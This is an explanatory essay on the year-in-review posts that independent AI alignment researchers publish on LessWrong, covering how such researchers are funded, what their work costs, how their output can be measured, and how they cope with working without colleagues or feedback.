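# Year-in-review posts by independent alignment researchers on LessWrong

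## What these posts are, who writes them and who pays for the work

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Many alignment researchers work for companies, universities or nonprofits. A smaller group works independently. They are self-employed, set their own research agendas and have no supervisor. Many of them live on grants that last a few months. At the end of a year or a grant, some publish a retrospective, a post reviewing their work over that period. They usually post on LessWrong, a discussion site where AI risk has long been a topic, or on the Alignment Forum, its more technical companion. The examples run from 2020 to 2026.

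### What goes into a retrospective

A full retrospective covers the author's plans, results, problems, working conditions and next steps. Few posts cover all of these equally. Steven Byrnes, who studies how human social instincts work in the brain and what that could mean for AI, comes close. In *My AGI safety research* (2025) he restates the plan from his previous review, which was to stop puzzling over neuroscience and apply what he already knew to the alignment problem. He did that, but it felt much slower than his 2024 research, and he compares it to wading through mud. The post's outline on the site's podcast, LessWrong (Curated & Popular), lists eight "thrusts" of work, from reward functions to the economics of superintelligence, followed by a plan for 2026. Because Byrnes publishes a plan each year, readers can compare it with his next review.

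Other authors pick one part and stay with it. Boris the Brave's *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025) covers only abandoned projects from a sabbatical, and only those with something left to teach; the successful ones have their own posts. James Lucassen's *Retrospective* is nearly all mistakes and surroundings, and he leaves the research findings for another post. Jay Bailey, a former software engineer, wrote *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* partly so that others could decide whether to copy the path. (Upskilling here means funded study to prepare for research, as opposed to producing new results.)

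In a research paper, the author argues for a result and normally leaves out the months of unsuccessful work, which are often the most useful part of a retrospective.

Funders also publish reports on individuals, but they tend to write them much earlier than researchers write their own reviews. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was for years the main source of small grants to people doing alignment work alone. In a report on the grants of late 2021, its managers Bergal, Habryka and colleagues highlighted those that looked most exciting "ex ante", meaning before anyone had done the work. Readers learn why the fund approved a grant, but seldom what the work produced.

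Staff write an organisation's annual review on behalf of the group, usually with donors in mind. One person's bad quarter is not visible in the group's combined results, but a solo researcher has no colleagues' work to offset it. Nobody else checks a solo retrospective, and the researcher may be about to apply for another grant.

### The examples and how well they fit

The set of posts is small and self-selected. After shutting down the support organisation AI Safety Support, JJ Hepburn heard from several people whose experience with funders had put them off applying again. At least one had drafted a post about it but did not feel comfortable publishing it. The people who had the worst experiences are therefore probably under-represented, though it is hard to say by how much.

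Several of the posts also fit the category only partly. Byrnes sets his own agenda, but the Astera Institute, a nonprofit, has supported him since August 2022, so he has not had to rely on a series of short grants. Lucassen began his year with contract work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit, and spent much of the rest in organised programmes. Bart Bussmann reviews only two months, while Richard Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) covers a four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher.

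Bailey later wrote a sequel, *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, because readers of the first post kept getting in touch. Alex Altair reviewed 2022 and later ran a research fellowship, which he describes in *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*. Abram Demski's project update *Understanding Trust* looks back on 2025, when he wrote a conference paper and a post for every day of November.

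There is less material from 2026 so far, mostly because the year is not over; Byrnes, for example, did not post his 2025 review until 11 December. The closest to a year-in-review post is a short note in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*. Duleba left MIRI near the start of the year to do technical alignment research independently, and was waiting to hear about a grant application when she wrote the note.

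| Author and post | Period reviewed | Who paid | What the author did next | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Möhn, *I'm leaving AI alignment* (March 2020) | Four years | Nine months of funding in 2019–20, thanks to the researcher Paul Christiano | Left the field | Partial: much longer than a year |
| Alex Altair, review of 2022 | One year | Unconfirmed | Ran the Dovetail fellowship | Good on period |
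| Jay Bailey, *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* (2022) | Five months | LTFF | Two months of research in Berkeley with MATS, a mentoring programme | Partial: study, under a year |
| Jay Bailey, *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* (about a year later) | First year of research | — | — | Partial: began inside MATS |
| Bart Bussmann, two-month review | Two months | — | — | Partial: short |
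| James Lucassen, *Retrospective* (2024) | About a year from the end of a MIRI contract | MIRI until the September; later funding not given | Took a job at the Software Engineering Institute | Partial: contract work, then programmes |
| Boris the Brave, *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (June 2025) | Half a year | Sabbatical | — | Partial: failed projects only |
| Steven Byrnes, *My AGI safety research* (December 2025) | 2025 | Astera Institute | Planned a further year of research | Partial: long-term support |
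| Abram Demski, *Understanding Trust* | 2025 | — | Planned to continue in 2026 | Partial: a project update |
| Gretta Duleba, shortform note (2026) | Start of 2026 | Had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Awaiting a decision | Partial: a note, not a review |

### The job as newcomers first hear of it

The best-known post promoting this way of working is John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). One later reviewer had sent the link to several people within a year. Wentworth was 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year and chose his own problems. Each grant application took about a day to write, and decisions typically came in about a month.

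By an "independent" researcher, Wentworth means someone who works out alone what to study, why it matters and what would count as progress. He sets aside people who are self-employed but follow a mentor's plan. He thinks alignment suits independent researchers because the field is pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers have not agreed on its basic questions, methods or standards of success. If nobody has framed the problem correctly, it helps to have people who aren't committed to the existing framings.

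Independent researchers cannot justify their choice of problem by pointing to a shared programme, so they have to explain it at length in writing, both to other researchers and to whoever pays them. Wentworth recommends starting from two questions associated with the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them? Wentworth, himself a grantee, guesses that a large majority of people who can answer both clearly do get paid, though he flagged this as speculative.

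He also passes on a rough model from Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, of what it took to convince the fund. An applicant usually needed one of three things:

1. an application that itself showed a grasp of the alignment problem and a real strategy, which was rare;
2. a reference from someone the managers knew and trusted;
3. public writing, such as LessWrong posts and comments, that showed the same grasp.

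Wentworth expected most newcomers to go by the third route. On that route, the application takes only a day because the applicant has already spent weeks or months writing the posts that persuade funders. Researchers also have a motive beyond candour for writing retrospectives, since a thoughtful public review of last year is decent evidence for next year's application.

Wentworth quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first grant in late 2019. He thought someone who knew from the start where they were heading could get a grant in a few months. Either way, a newcomer needs runway, the time a person can keep working before their money runs out.

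The LTFF's own figures suggest that he did receive these terms, but that they were well above what a beginner could expect. Bergal and colleagues list $50,000 for six months of his general research among the round's highlights. In the same round, a recent physics graduate got $4,800 for a three-month project on how fast AI might advance, and a pseudonymous researcher got $14,125 for three months on a tool for interpreting neural networks. Adam Shimi, already on a grant for independent alignment research, needed a $17,355 top-up because money was tight. The fund accepted 54% of applications, not counting those it rejected at first glance.

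### The replies

Some commenters on Wentworth's post urged caution. One worried about people who long for the imagined lifestyle, as the commenter had at times in the past, and said the enthusiasm could do real damage to someone without savings or family to fall back on. This commenter advised readers to look after their own finances first and to set a deadline in advance, after which they would look for a job if they had not reached a set income. Another had taken almost no risk, doing alignment as a hobby alongside an industry job until new income was secured, but admitted that this depends on having a job that leaves some energy for it.

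A third objector preferred academia or industry, partly for the stability but mainly for the standards. In their view, a paper at a good conference, with citations, is evidence of progress, and a supervisor shortens the years it takes to develop good intuitions. They saw the field's lack of a paradigm as a defect to fix, and thought that people who stay at the level of research agendas for too long may get little done.

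Which option is better depends on the work. Someone building tools to inspect neural networks can submit to ordinary conferences and find a supervisor who knows the methods, but someone trying to say what an agent is will find fewer suitable conferences and supervisors. Wentworth was writing for people doing the second kind of work and for people who already had the technical skills, and many of his readers were presumably in neither group.

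### Grants to individuals in late 2026

Wentworth's advice on money is now out of date. In 2021 he called the LTFF the best grantmaker for this work and reported its complaint that it lacked good projects to fund. Applicants' experience later got worse in some respects. Hepburn describes overdue decisions and sleep lost over when to send another follow-up email, and argues that a reliable date matters more to an applicant than a fast answer. Renewals were especially upsetting. Hepburn knew someone who had a year's funding, reapplied and was rejected, and compares the feeling to being "fired by someone I have never met".

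In August 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they were closing it, because they had other work they thought more valuable and other grantmakers had moved into the area. The fund's head also wrote of legal friction, since grants to individuals were among those that took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the charity that housed the fund. Legal friction had also affected a grant in 2021, when Bergal and colleagues passed Wentworth's grant to a private donor because open-ended research might fall outside what a charity could pay for.

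According to EA Funds, the LTFF's parent, the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in all, or under $43,000 each on average. EA Funds has replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team and about $1 million to start with. Individuals can apply at any time, and grants will typically be below $150,000. But the new team says it is worried about a shortage of organisations. It thinks the field has plenty of ways to develop people and far fewer ways to start new groups. Independent researchers who want to continue for another year are eligible, but the team describes other applicants with more enthusiasm.

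About three-quarters of the LTFF's remaining money, some $2.8 million, goes to existing applicants and similar projects. Much of it goes through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka launched in July 2026. The platform's evaluators rank projects, and donors decide which evaluators to follow and how far. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Habryka expected the first round to pay out $15–25 million, with further rounds about every three months. By November the site showed that round as decided and applications as open.

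The practical terms are fairly good for a solo researcher. The application has four required sections, covering the work, the use of the money, the people and the logistics. Lightcone Commons will provide fiscal sponsorship to individuals whose work counts as charitable, meaning a charity receives the donation and passes it on. Applicants in Russia and India probably can't get funding, because Habryka has found it close to impossible to send money there.

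Manifund, a website where individuals post projects publicly and donors fund them, offers faster funding. It also runs "regranting", in which donors give a budget to people who know the field, and those people make grants on their own judgement. For 2025, Manifund described grants of $5,000 to $50,000 that could reach a bank account in under a week when necessary. *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund's appeal for money to repeat the programme, reports that its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Among the successes it lists is Joseph Bloom, who had worked independently for six months when a $25,000 grant in 2023 paid for six more. He used the time to release a widely used interpretability library and now leads model transparency work at the UK's AI Security Institute. Manifund chose its best cases for the appeal, so they are little evidence of what the typical grant achieves. Manifund's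 *Why self-fund your regranting* lists independent researchers among the recipients of many of its best regrants.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is much larger, but its offer is narrower. Its *Career development and transition funding* supports individuals through graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and periods of exploration. Proposals are limited to 250 words, and staff aim to review them within six weeks. In May 2026 they began assessing applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, for a period of several weeks. Applicants have to explain how the grant will help them into a career that reduces catastrophic risk. This suits a software engineer with a plan like Bailey's rather well, but is a poor fit for someone in a third year of independent research. None of the four past recipients profiled on the programme's page went on to work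 as an independent researcher.

More money is available than in 2021, and from more funders, but few people are available to read the applications. Coefficient Giving's recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists hoping to give tens of billions of dollars within several years, with very few advisers to find and vet projects. A $40,000 request from one person competes for those advisers' attention with proposals many times its size.

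The money may also be less secure than it looks. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, begins *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) with the possibility that the leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. He suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the two largest named backers of Lightcone Commons' first round, are heavily exposed to such a fall.

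## Recording what the year produced and what it cost

Unlike most employees, an independent researcher has no targets set by somebody else, only their own plan, if they wrote one. Steven Byrnes writes a plan more consistently than the other authors here, and his reviews of 2022, 2024 and 2025 (he skipped 2023) are the fullest model of how to account for a year. He restates the plan, lists his work by project, says what he learned and what he dropped, and sets the next plan.

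### How Byrnes accounts for a year

Byrnes explains early in each review why the work might matter. He expects someone will eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI) around a learning algorithm like the human brain's. The developers will need a reward function, the part of the program that scores what happens and so shapes the system's motivations, and nobody yet knows how to write a suitable one. Byrnes hopes they will find good ideas when they search the literature. He repeated this threat model, with minor updates, in the 2026 edition of *My AGI safety research*, which he posted on 4 December 2026.

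In the 2024 and 2025 editions he also guesses that large language models will plateau before they reach AGI as he defines it, though he grants that they haven't plateaued yet. The value of his output depends heavily on that guess, so someone who expects language models to reach AGI first will probably value his year's work much less, however many posts he wrote.

Reviews also look back at the previous year's plan, which people often remember as tidier than it was. In the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes says he carried out his plan to turn from neuroscience to alignment. The plan he published in the 2024 edition was looser. He expected to start 2025 with big-picture thinking about AGI and then probably return to neuroscience. He also expected to rework some posts into a peer-reviewed paper for a neuroscience journal that spring. Neuroscience instead stayed on hiatus all year,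 and he does not mention the journal paper in the 2025 review, though he may well have been right to change course.

His lists of work vary in how much they show about how he spent his time. For 2022, he went through the year in order. Until May he spent nearly all his working hours on a 15-post introduction to brain-like AGI. Late spring and summer went on a backlog of small tasks, a family bout of COVID, a holiday, two conferences and a change of job, and he admits that he got little research done. For the rest of the year, he spent about 45% of his time on his main project, the study of human social instincts, 45% on other research and 10% on outreach. The main project therefore got somewhat less than three months in that half of the year, an estimate that few retrospectives give enough detail to make.

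He doesn't say how much time he spent on each of the eight "thrusts" of 2025, and arguments with economists get a heading just as reward functions do. He does give durations for a few items, including a day or two answering a blog series on innate drives and a week on the heritability of human traits. The heritability work looked like a detour, but he says it has been very useful since.

His progress is easiest to see across several years. At the end of 2022 he wrote that he still did not know how social instincts work. In 2024 he followed many leads, most of them dead ends, and finished with a sketch of how the brain might produce compassion, spite and the drive to feel liked or admired. The sketch gave other people a theory to criticise, but many details remained hazy, and he warned that further progress might need measurements nobody has yet made of tiny groups of brain cells.

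The 2025 work was harder to assess. Byrnes says he finds neuroscience easier than alignment because experiments already exist, an answer certainly exists, and each puzzle is small and surrounded by things he already understands. He had none of these advantages in alignment. To keep his spirits up, he kept a list of things he thought he had learned since 2024, which got pretty long.

He also states his doubts about both of the approaches he has had in mind since at least 2022:

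- **Give the AI particular desires directly**, such as wanting to follow the law. Byrnes worries that the AI will keep learning, meet new situations and stretch its concepts, and that the desires may not survive this. It would also be a motivation system unlike that of any agent that has ever existed.
- **Build something like human social instincts into the reward function.** At least a few humans turn out wise and kind, so this can work in principle. But the instincts may only have good effects in an agent that runs at human speed, lives in a human society and faces others of comparable power, for as long as it runs. Byrnes doubts that developers can build AGI under those conditions.

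He calls each of them a "hacky mess". Partway through the year he realised that they were two points on a spectrum, but this didn't help much because he came to dislike the whole spectrum. This account is more useful than a claim of steady progress, though a grantmaker might find it discouraging, because another researcher can see exactly where he is stuck and either work on that problem or avoid it.

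### Naming what was dropped

Byrnes describes his abandoned work briefly. In 2025 he meant to write about multipolar scenarios, in which many powerful AI systems compete and none dominates, but he ended up with a pile of notes and a lot of confusion. By then he more strongly expected a single system to dominate, so he decided the question was probably moot and gave up for the time being. He also published part of his neuroscience to-do list in case any reader wanted to take something on.

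Boris the Brave devoted a separate post, *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, to three abandoned attempts to understand how neural networks work internally. For each project, he explains what he tried, what he found and, usually, why it went no further.

One project began from other researchers' finding that language models represent numbers along a helix and use the angles to add. Adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product, so Boris wondered whether models multiply by adding logarithms in the same way. He found a direction in the model's internal activity that tracked the logarithm of a number. But his ablation tests, which disable part of a model to see whether its behaviour changes, showed no significant effect, and he saw no sign of the angles.

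For another project he trained a small model to memorise random true-or-false facts. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had told him the problem was "cursed". Boris worked out that part of the reason was that what the model learns depends on coincidences in the random facts, so it has no meaning to recover. He also found that the model could store about two bits per parameter, and later learned that this was a standard result.

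The last was a new kind of sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting a network's activity into readable features. It needed less compute, and he cut its reconstruction error by 10%, but he could not convince himself that the features were good enough to justify more time.

Somebody about to start on any of these projects could save weeks by reading the post. One commenter objected to the word "failed" because each project had a write-up, and most failed projects never get that far. The commenter wanted to hear about projects that ended earlier, preferably with some embarrassing blunders. The complaint is fair, since even this list of failures is a selection of the better ones. The next instalment replaced "failed" with "minor" in its title, *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)*.

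### Setting a plan that someone can check

Byrnes's main goal for 2026, as for 2025, was to solve the alignment problem for brain-like AGI, prove that it has no solution, or make progress towards either. Almost any year's work would count as progress, so his narrower commitments are easier to check. He planned to directly address what would happen if an AGI had something like human social instincts, and to keep working on whether desires planted in an AI survive further learning. He also wanted a solution to include pseudocode (a program written out in plain terms) for reward functions and training environments.

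He ends his plans with a sentence inviting anyone who thinks he should spend his time differently to make their case. For a solo researcher, this is about the closest substitute for a planning meeting.

Abram Demski's account of 2025 is much shorter, at about a page. He wrote it in January 2026, mainly because Manifund had nudged him for an update on his project there. It covers mentoring, papers, posts, some late videos and the state of his funding. Without the nudge there might be no record of his year, which is a good reason for funders to send reminders. He wrote less than Byrnes about what he had learned, but he did acknowledge that the videos were late. He had recorded most of his project meetings in spring 2025 to publish a detailed explanation of his research. The editing stalled because he dislikes listening to himself talk, and by January he had posted two videos, with more on the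 way.

### What each measure of output shows

Posts are the easiest output to count, and they show that a researcher did some work and explained it publicly, but the count depends a lot on circumstances. Demski wrote his daily November posts at Inkhaven, a writing residency that he considers a big success because he got to many things he had long wanted to write about. He also found it exhausting and thinks some of the posts may be rougher than if he had followed his usual process. November was surely his best month of the year by post count, though an earlier month spent thinking hard without posting would not have added to that count.

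Votes are an even worse measure of a researcher's work, since a joke can become someone's top post while their main project goes unpublished. In the third quarter of 2025, Boris wanted to give AI models the Myers-Briggs personality test, but the scoring rules weren't free, so he used silly online quizzes instead. The resulting post, which announced that the AI model Claude belongs in the *Harry Potter* house Ravenclaw, became his most upvoted on LessWrong, to his annoyance. His main work that quarter was a test environment for AI control, built with the nonprofit Redwood Research. He didn't describe it because Redwood has a high bar for publication and the work wasn't ready.

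Papers carry more weight with outsiders, and a paper at least shows that the author could put the argument into a standard form. Demski published two in 2025, but he had drafted the first in 2024 and calls the second an incremental improvement. In the first, an agent's actions either modify the agent, with known and certain effects, or leave it unchanged. In the second, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. That is a real generalisation, but "two papers in 2025" suggests more new work than he describes.

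Byrnes had the opposite problem. Several people told him they wanted to cite his 15-post introduction but were unable or unwilling to put forum posts in a bibliography. So in 2025 a helper converted the series into a 200-page PDF, and Byrnes put it on a preprint server. The research was several years old by then, so a funder who counted only papers would have missed it until 2025 and then credited it to the wrong year.

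Demski also mentored four people in spring 2025 through AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme. Two of them became co-authors on his first paper, but a draft existed before the mentoring began, and Demski describes the paper as both an input to the project and an output of it. The weekly meetings continued after the programme ended, which is a better sign that the mentoring was useful. The mentees' later work would be stronger evidence, but a review written within a year will usually come too early to include it.

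Researchers like Byrnes are mostly trying to produce understanding. His list of things he now knows is probably the most relevant measure of his year, but it is also the hardest to audit because he mentions it without publishing it. Readers can see part of it in his glossary of terms for thinking about reward functions, all of which he made up or started using in 2025 and now finds indispensable. A researcher who keeps such a list could publish five entries, each with a note on what they believed before. This would take about an hour and give readers something to dispute.

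None of these measures shows whether the work was worth doing. Byrnes opens his reviews with a quotation about the danger of succeeding at something that doesn't matter. In a footnote, he adds that nearly everyone in the field thinks many of their colleagues' projects would make things worse if they succeeded.

The same disagreement came up when Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, thanked people who had taken risks on ambitious safety research that failed. He argued that jobs and funding push researchers away from ambition. He had meant to list examples but felt uncomfortable choosing whose work to include. A commenter, Buck, wanted him to praise only directions that had looked worthwhile at the start. Buck thinks that mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of neural networks, was probably bad for the field overall because of what its researchers could have done instead.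 On that view, better results would not have fixed the problem with Boris's three projects. Braun is right that failure alone is nothing to be ashamed of, but an author who reports a failure should also explain why the attempt looked worth making.

### What a year costs

The authors say much less about money than about output. Byrnes thanks the Astera Institute without giving a sum. Demski says that grants and donations paid for his research in 2025 and 2026 "at specific price points", but doesn't list them. But Richard Möhn writes in *I'm leaving AI alignment* that he settled on $5,000 a month.

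At that rate, a year costs $60,000 and a nine-month grant brings in $45,000, which leaves $15,000 to find. Möhn faced this kind of gap because his own funding covered nine months, although he does not say how much he received.

The $5,000 was not all spending money either. As in effect a freelancer, he also had to:

- pay his own social insurance;
- take time off to do his accounts and taxes;
- save for dry periods between grants.

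Travel was an additional expense. He lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, far from other alignment researchers, and felt he lacked the time and money to travel to some of the events where he might have met them.

If nine months' pay has to last twelve months, $45,000 comes to $3,750 a month before insurance and tax. To have the full $5,000 every month, he would have needed about $6,670 in each paid month. An applicant who asks for nine months at their bare monthly cost will therefore run out of money unless the next grant arrives exactly on time.

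John Wentworth's $50,000 for six months looks much more generous, at about $8,330 a month. With nothing to follow it, though, it would last ten months at Möhn's rate and fall $10,000 short of a year. Bergal and colleagues list other grants from the same late-2021 round that allow a comparison:

| Recipient and purpose | Grant | Period | Per month | How long it lasts at $5,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
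| Anonymous, with a strong record in alignment research | $90,000 | 6 months | $15,000 | 18 months |
| John Wentworth, general research | $50,000 | 6 months | $8,333 | 10 months |
| Aysajan Eziz, apprenticeship with Wentworth | $45,000 | 9 months | $5,000 | 9 months |
| "Gurkenglas", interpretability tool | $14,125 | 3 months | $4,708 | Under 3 months |
| Benedikt Hoeltgen, research with a group at Oxford | $19,020 | 10 months | $1,902 | Under 4 months |
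| Anson Ho, study of how fast AI might advance | $4,800 | 3 months | $1,600 | Under 1 month |

The top rate is more than nine times the bottom one. Some of these people may have worked part-time or had other income, so they may not have lived on the lower amounts alone. But a newcomer who budgets from Wentworth's terms is relying on one of the best-paid cases in the round. Möhn's figure is also old, and Kagoshima is cheaper than Berkeley or London. For most people starting now, $5,000 a month is probably closer to the minimum than the average.

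Research expenses vary even more than living costs. Byrnes mostly reads, thinks and writes, while someone who runs experiments on large models also has to pay for computing, which can cost more than supporting the researcher.

### Whether a grant can be too small

The most detailed recent account of these costs comes from Coordinal Research, a small organisation that tried to build a platform to run AI safety experiments automatically. Its founder worked with one co-founder at a time, then alone, and wound it down in 2026.

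The founder and a co-founder spent most of the first half of 2025 on grant applications and demos, pitched to four funders and got no grants. The founder found the usual advice to limit the hours spent on an application unrealistic. (Wentworth had estimated about a day for each.) Meanwhile, the founder was spending $5,000 a month from personal savings, so a six-month wait for a decision would cost $30,000.

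Coordinal raised $125,000. The founder estimates that more than half of a sum like that goes to computing and contractors, which leaves less than $62,500. Split between two people over six months, that is at most about $5,200 a month each, which is close to Möhn's figure and a low salary for the San Francisco Bay Area. The founder concluded that a grant too small for the work may do net harm, because it keeps people trying without giving them enough to succeed. The founder thinks work like this needs six to twelve months at a time without having to think about fundraising.

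Coordinal's history supports this only in part. The $125,000 was an investment, not a grant, and it came with the legal work of setting up a company. The founder now thinks that independent funding and a loose affiliation, without an organisation, might have been better.

It is also unclear whether the sum was too small for the most persuasive part of the work. In early 2026 the founder spent about a month and $30,000 of computing running the system on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution. The average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624. The founder regrets being too frugal and wishes they had run the experiments six to ten months earlier instead of building the platform. The problem was therefore as much what the money was spent on as how little there was. Even these results did not bring in funding. Coefficient Giving turned down a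 $1 million budget in April 2026, citing too little research experience.

Small grants have also worked, mostly where the task was small or the recipient had another income. In the 2021 round, Bergal and colleagues gave Nick Wilson, a public health professor, $27,000 to hire help for a study of which islands might survive a catastrophe that blocks out the sun. The study was finished by the time they published their report. They also gave $8,000 to a doctoral student with a temporary shortfall. Joseph Bloom released his interpretability library on a Manifund grant of about $4,170 a month, less than Möhn's rate, so a grant of that size can be enough.

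Möhn's case is closer to what Coordinal's founder describes. Möhn's funding paid for months of self-study, which he later judged too little to close the gap in his knowledge, and it ran out before he had results that would persuade anyone to renew it. A larger grant might have helped, or it might have prolonged the same mistake.

So the claim seems right for work with a high minimum cost, such as a platform that needs two engineers and a lot of computing. It is much weaker for one person doing research on a laptop. Applicants can check whether it applies to them by estimating the cost of reaching the next result that would convince a funder, then adding a few months of living costs for the wait. If the grant doesn't cover the total, they should ask for more or choose a smaller project.

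Raising money early also shortens the dangerous period. When Demski wrote his update in January 2026, he already had funding for all of that year and was asking for money for 2027.

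## Working alone: feedback, company and accountability

Even with enough money for a year, a solo researcher has to arrange things that most employees get automatically: people nearby, colleagues who notice when the work is going wrong, and a manager who expects to see something by a certain date. Company, feedback and accountability are separate problems, and fixing one may do nothing for the others, though researchers tend to attribute the loss of all three to "working alone" in their retrospectives. For example, renting a desk in a busy office provides company but doesn't help a researcher judge whether their research question was worth asking.

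### A year with almost no feedback

Alex Altair's review of 2022, *My first year in AI alignment*, describes how he found a remedy for one problem of working alone but was left with another. He began the year expecting to return to software engineering. Instead he took an introductory course on AI safety. For its final project he gave himself four weeks to figure out what optimization is, and he was still working on it at the end of the year.

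By then he felt he could answer any question about optimization he came across, but he had much less idea whether this was useful to anyone else. When he explained the work, people mostly said something like "huh, neat". Nobody told him it was wrong or wanted to use it in their own research. He hadn't proved a theorem, and he got almost no feedback on how to divide his time between research, studying mathematics and reading about other people's work.

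In December he tried applying his ideas to other alignment problems. The results were inconclusive, which he counted as evidence against the ideas. This seems like a good test, worth running much earlier. A researcher learns little from other people's polite interest, but learns something by trying their own concept on a new problem, even if nobody else cares about it.

Altair had no research partners, mentors or students, which he called an ongoing failure on his part. After he published the review, commenters gave him some of what he had been missing. One reader loved his optimization posts and said that being able to answer any question on the topic would be hugely valuable. Another had begun trying to make sense of the subject themselves and expected to give up within a couple of weeks. They compared approaches and found a lot of overlap. Altair replied that the interest helped him understand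 how his work might be valuable. He could have had some of this feedback months earlier by posting a rough version.

### Paying for company

Altair also has a lifelong attention problem, which had mostly kept him from intellectual work, and stimulants barely help. Halfway through 2022 he tried body-doubling, in which someone sits next to him while he works, and he called it the best intervention so far. He mostly hired sociable graduate students who had their own computer work to do, and paid them minimum wage. He spent about 20% of the time talking through his problems with them. By his account, each extra hour he scheduled was an extra hour of research, and the difficulty was finding people to fill more than 40 hours a week.

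He doesn't give a total cost. For example, 40 hours a week at $15 an hour would cost $600 a week, or about $31,000 a year. Richard Möhn's $5,000 a month is about $1,150 a week, so full-time company would raise the cost of a researcher like him by about half.

Whether a paid companion is good value depends on how much the researcher gets done alone. On these figures, a 40-hour week with a companion costs about $44 per hour of research. Working alone costs more per hour than that if the researcher manages fewer than about 26 hours a week. For someone who manages 35, full-time company would be a waste of money, though a few afternoons might not be.

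Experimental evidence that company helps people work is thin. Ara, Rahim and colleagues (2025), in *You Are Not Alone*, asked 12 adults with ADHD to lay bricks in virtual reality alone, with a human companion, and with a companion they believed to be an AI. Participants finished faster and felt they concentrated better with either companion than alone. But the paper also cites two earlier studies, one of them with ADHD participants, that found no significant effect, even though participants thought the company motivated them. Tan, Hegemann and Gerken (2026), in *A Roadmap of Mixed Reality Body Doubling for Adults with ADHD*, knew of only a small number of papers and master's theses on the subject.

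People can therefore feel helped without getting more done, so Altair's report should be treated with some caution. Bricklaying is also very different from mathematics. Still, Altair had struggled with his attention all his life and was probably a fair judge of whether he was working, though it is much harder to judge the quality of one's own work.

Body-doubling can also provide some accountability. In *Adult ADHD in Cultural Ecosocial Niches*, an interview study, one participant describes taking an hour out of a busy workday at home to cook lentils because nobody was there to hold them accountable. The participant now makes a point of going to the office. Altair's students, whom he was paying, could presumably notice if he stopped working, but they were in no position to object if he spent a month on the wrong question.

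### From one researcher to a group

Altair later recruited the research partners he lacked. He led a project at AI Safety Camp as an experiment, and in 2024 the LTFF gave him a grant to pay someone to work with him on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are. His advertisement, *Work with me on agent foundations*, offered $25 an hour for 20 hours a week over three months, with two to five meetings a week and a write-up at the end. He ended up with four fellows, and the group became Dovetail.

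By the following February, Altair had paid the fellows about $24,000 of the $60,000 grant for roughly 1,000 hours of work. They had written four explanatory posts and two with small original results, but no papers. He did have company by then. The fellows organised their own reading sessions, and their chat server got so busy that he stopped following every conversation.

He was still very unsure how good he was. He had received funding and almost entirely positive anonymous feedback, but he had seen other people repeatedly get both while, in his opinion, using the resources poorly. He also noted that he had not produced a result in three years of research.

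Part of the difficulty was that he let the fellows choose the projects that interested them most, so the four of them worked on four different projects. They collaborated less as a result, and he couldn't keep up with the technical details. He wished he had asked them to present their work to each other a few weeks in. When everyone in a group works on something different, they may get little more useful criticism than they would alone.

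The next round had a second leader and more money, which came from ARIA, a British government research agency. Dovetail (2025) advertised ten-week fellowships under Altair and Alfred Harwood, with the possibility of extending some to a year. The advertisement listed concrete problems, including one based on an existing theorem that any agent good enough at a wide range of goals must contain enough information to reconstruct its environment. Dovetail wanted someone to get the same result from a more plausible set of goals.

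Santiago Cifuentes joined in November 2025 and had a paper on this theorem by early February. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that the result holds with far fewer goals, and for agents that act partly at random or can't see their whole environment.

The basic proof gives the agent a choice between two goals. Both require it to take some action *n* times in a given situation. One goal is achieved if a particular outcome follows at most *k* times, and the other if it follows more than *k* times. A competent agent will favour whichever goal is more likely to succeed. An observer can vary *k*, find where the agent's preference switches, and use that to estimate how often the outcome follows the action. Repeating this for every action and outcome gives a map of the environment.

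Dovetail had warned applicants that results on its questions seemed to take longer than ten weeks, so about three months was quick. It helped that the problem was to prove a stronger version of a known theorem, which has a clear test of success that "what is optimization?" lacks. In 2022 Altair had found the idea of someone handing him a research problem bizarre. But a solo theorist who works on one such problem alongside the vaguer ones will at least find out whether they can solve it, though other people still have to judge whether the theorem is useful for alignment.

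Dovetail has continued to grow by recruiting. In April 2026, the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) posted a notice for another paid ten-week fellowship, open to strong mathematicians with no AI safety experience.

### A month at home and a month in an office

Bart Bussmann tested independent research before committing to it. In 2023, with LTFF funding, he spent two months moving between areas of alignment. In each area he looked for an open problem, worked on it for a week or two, and tracked how hopeful he felt and how much progress he made.

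He spent the first month at home and the second at a desk in a local effective altruism office, which he says made a lot of difference. Colleagues got him to take breaks, which he found much more refreshing with someone to chat to. They also gave him quick feedback and listened to his frustrations when he got stuck. He had a month's practice by the time he moved, so some of the improvement might have come anyway.

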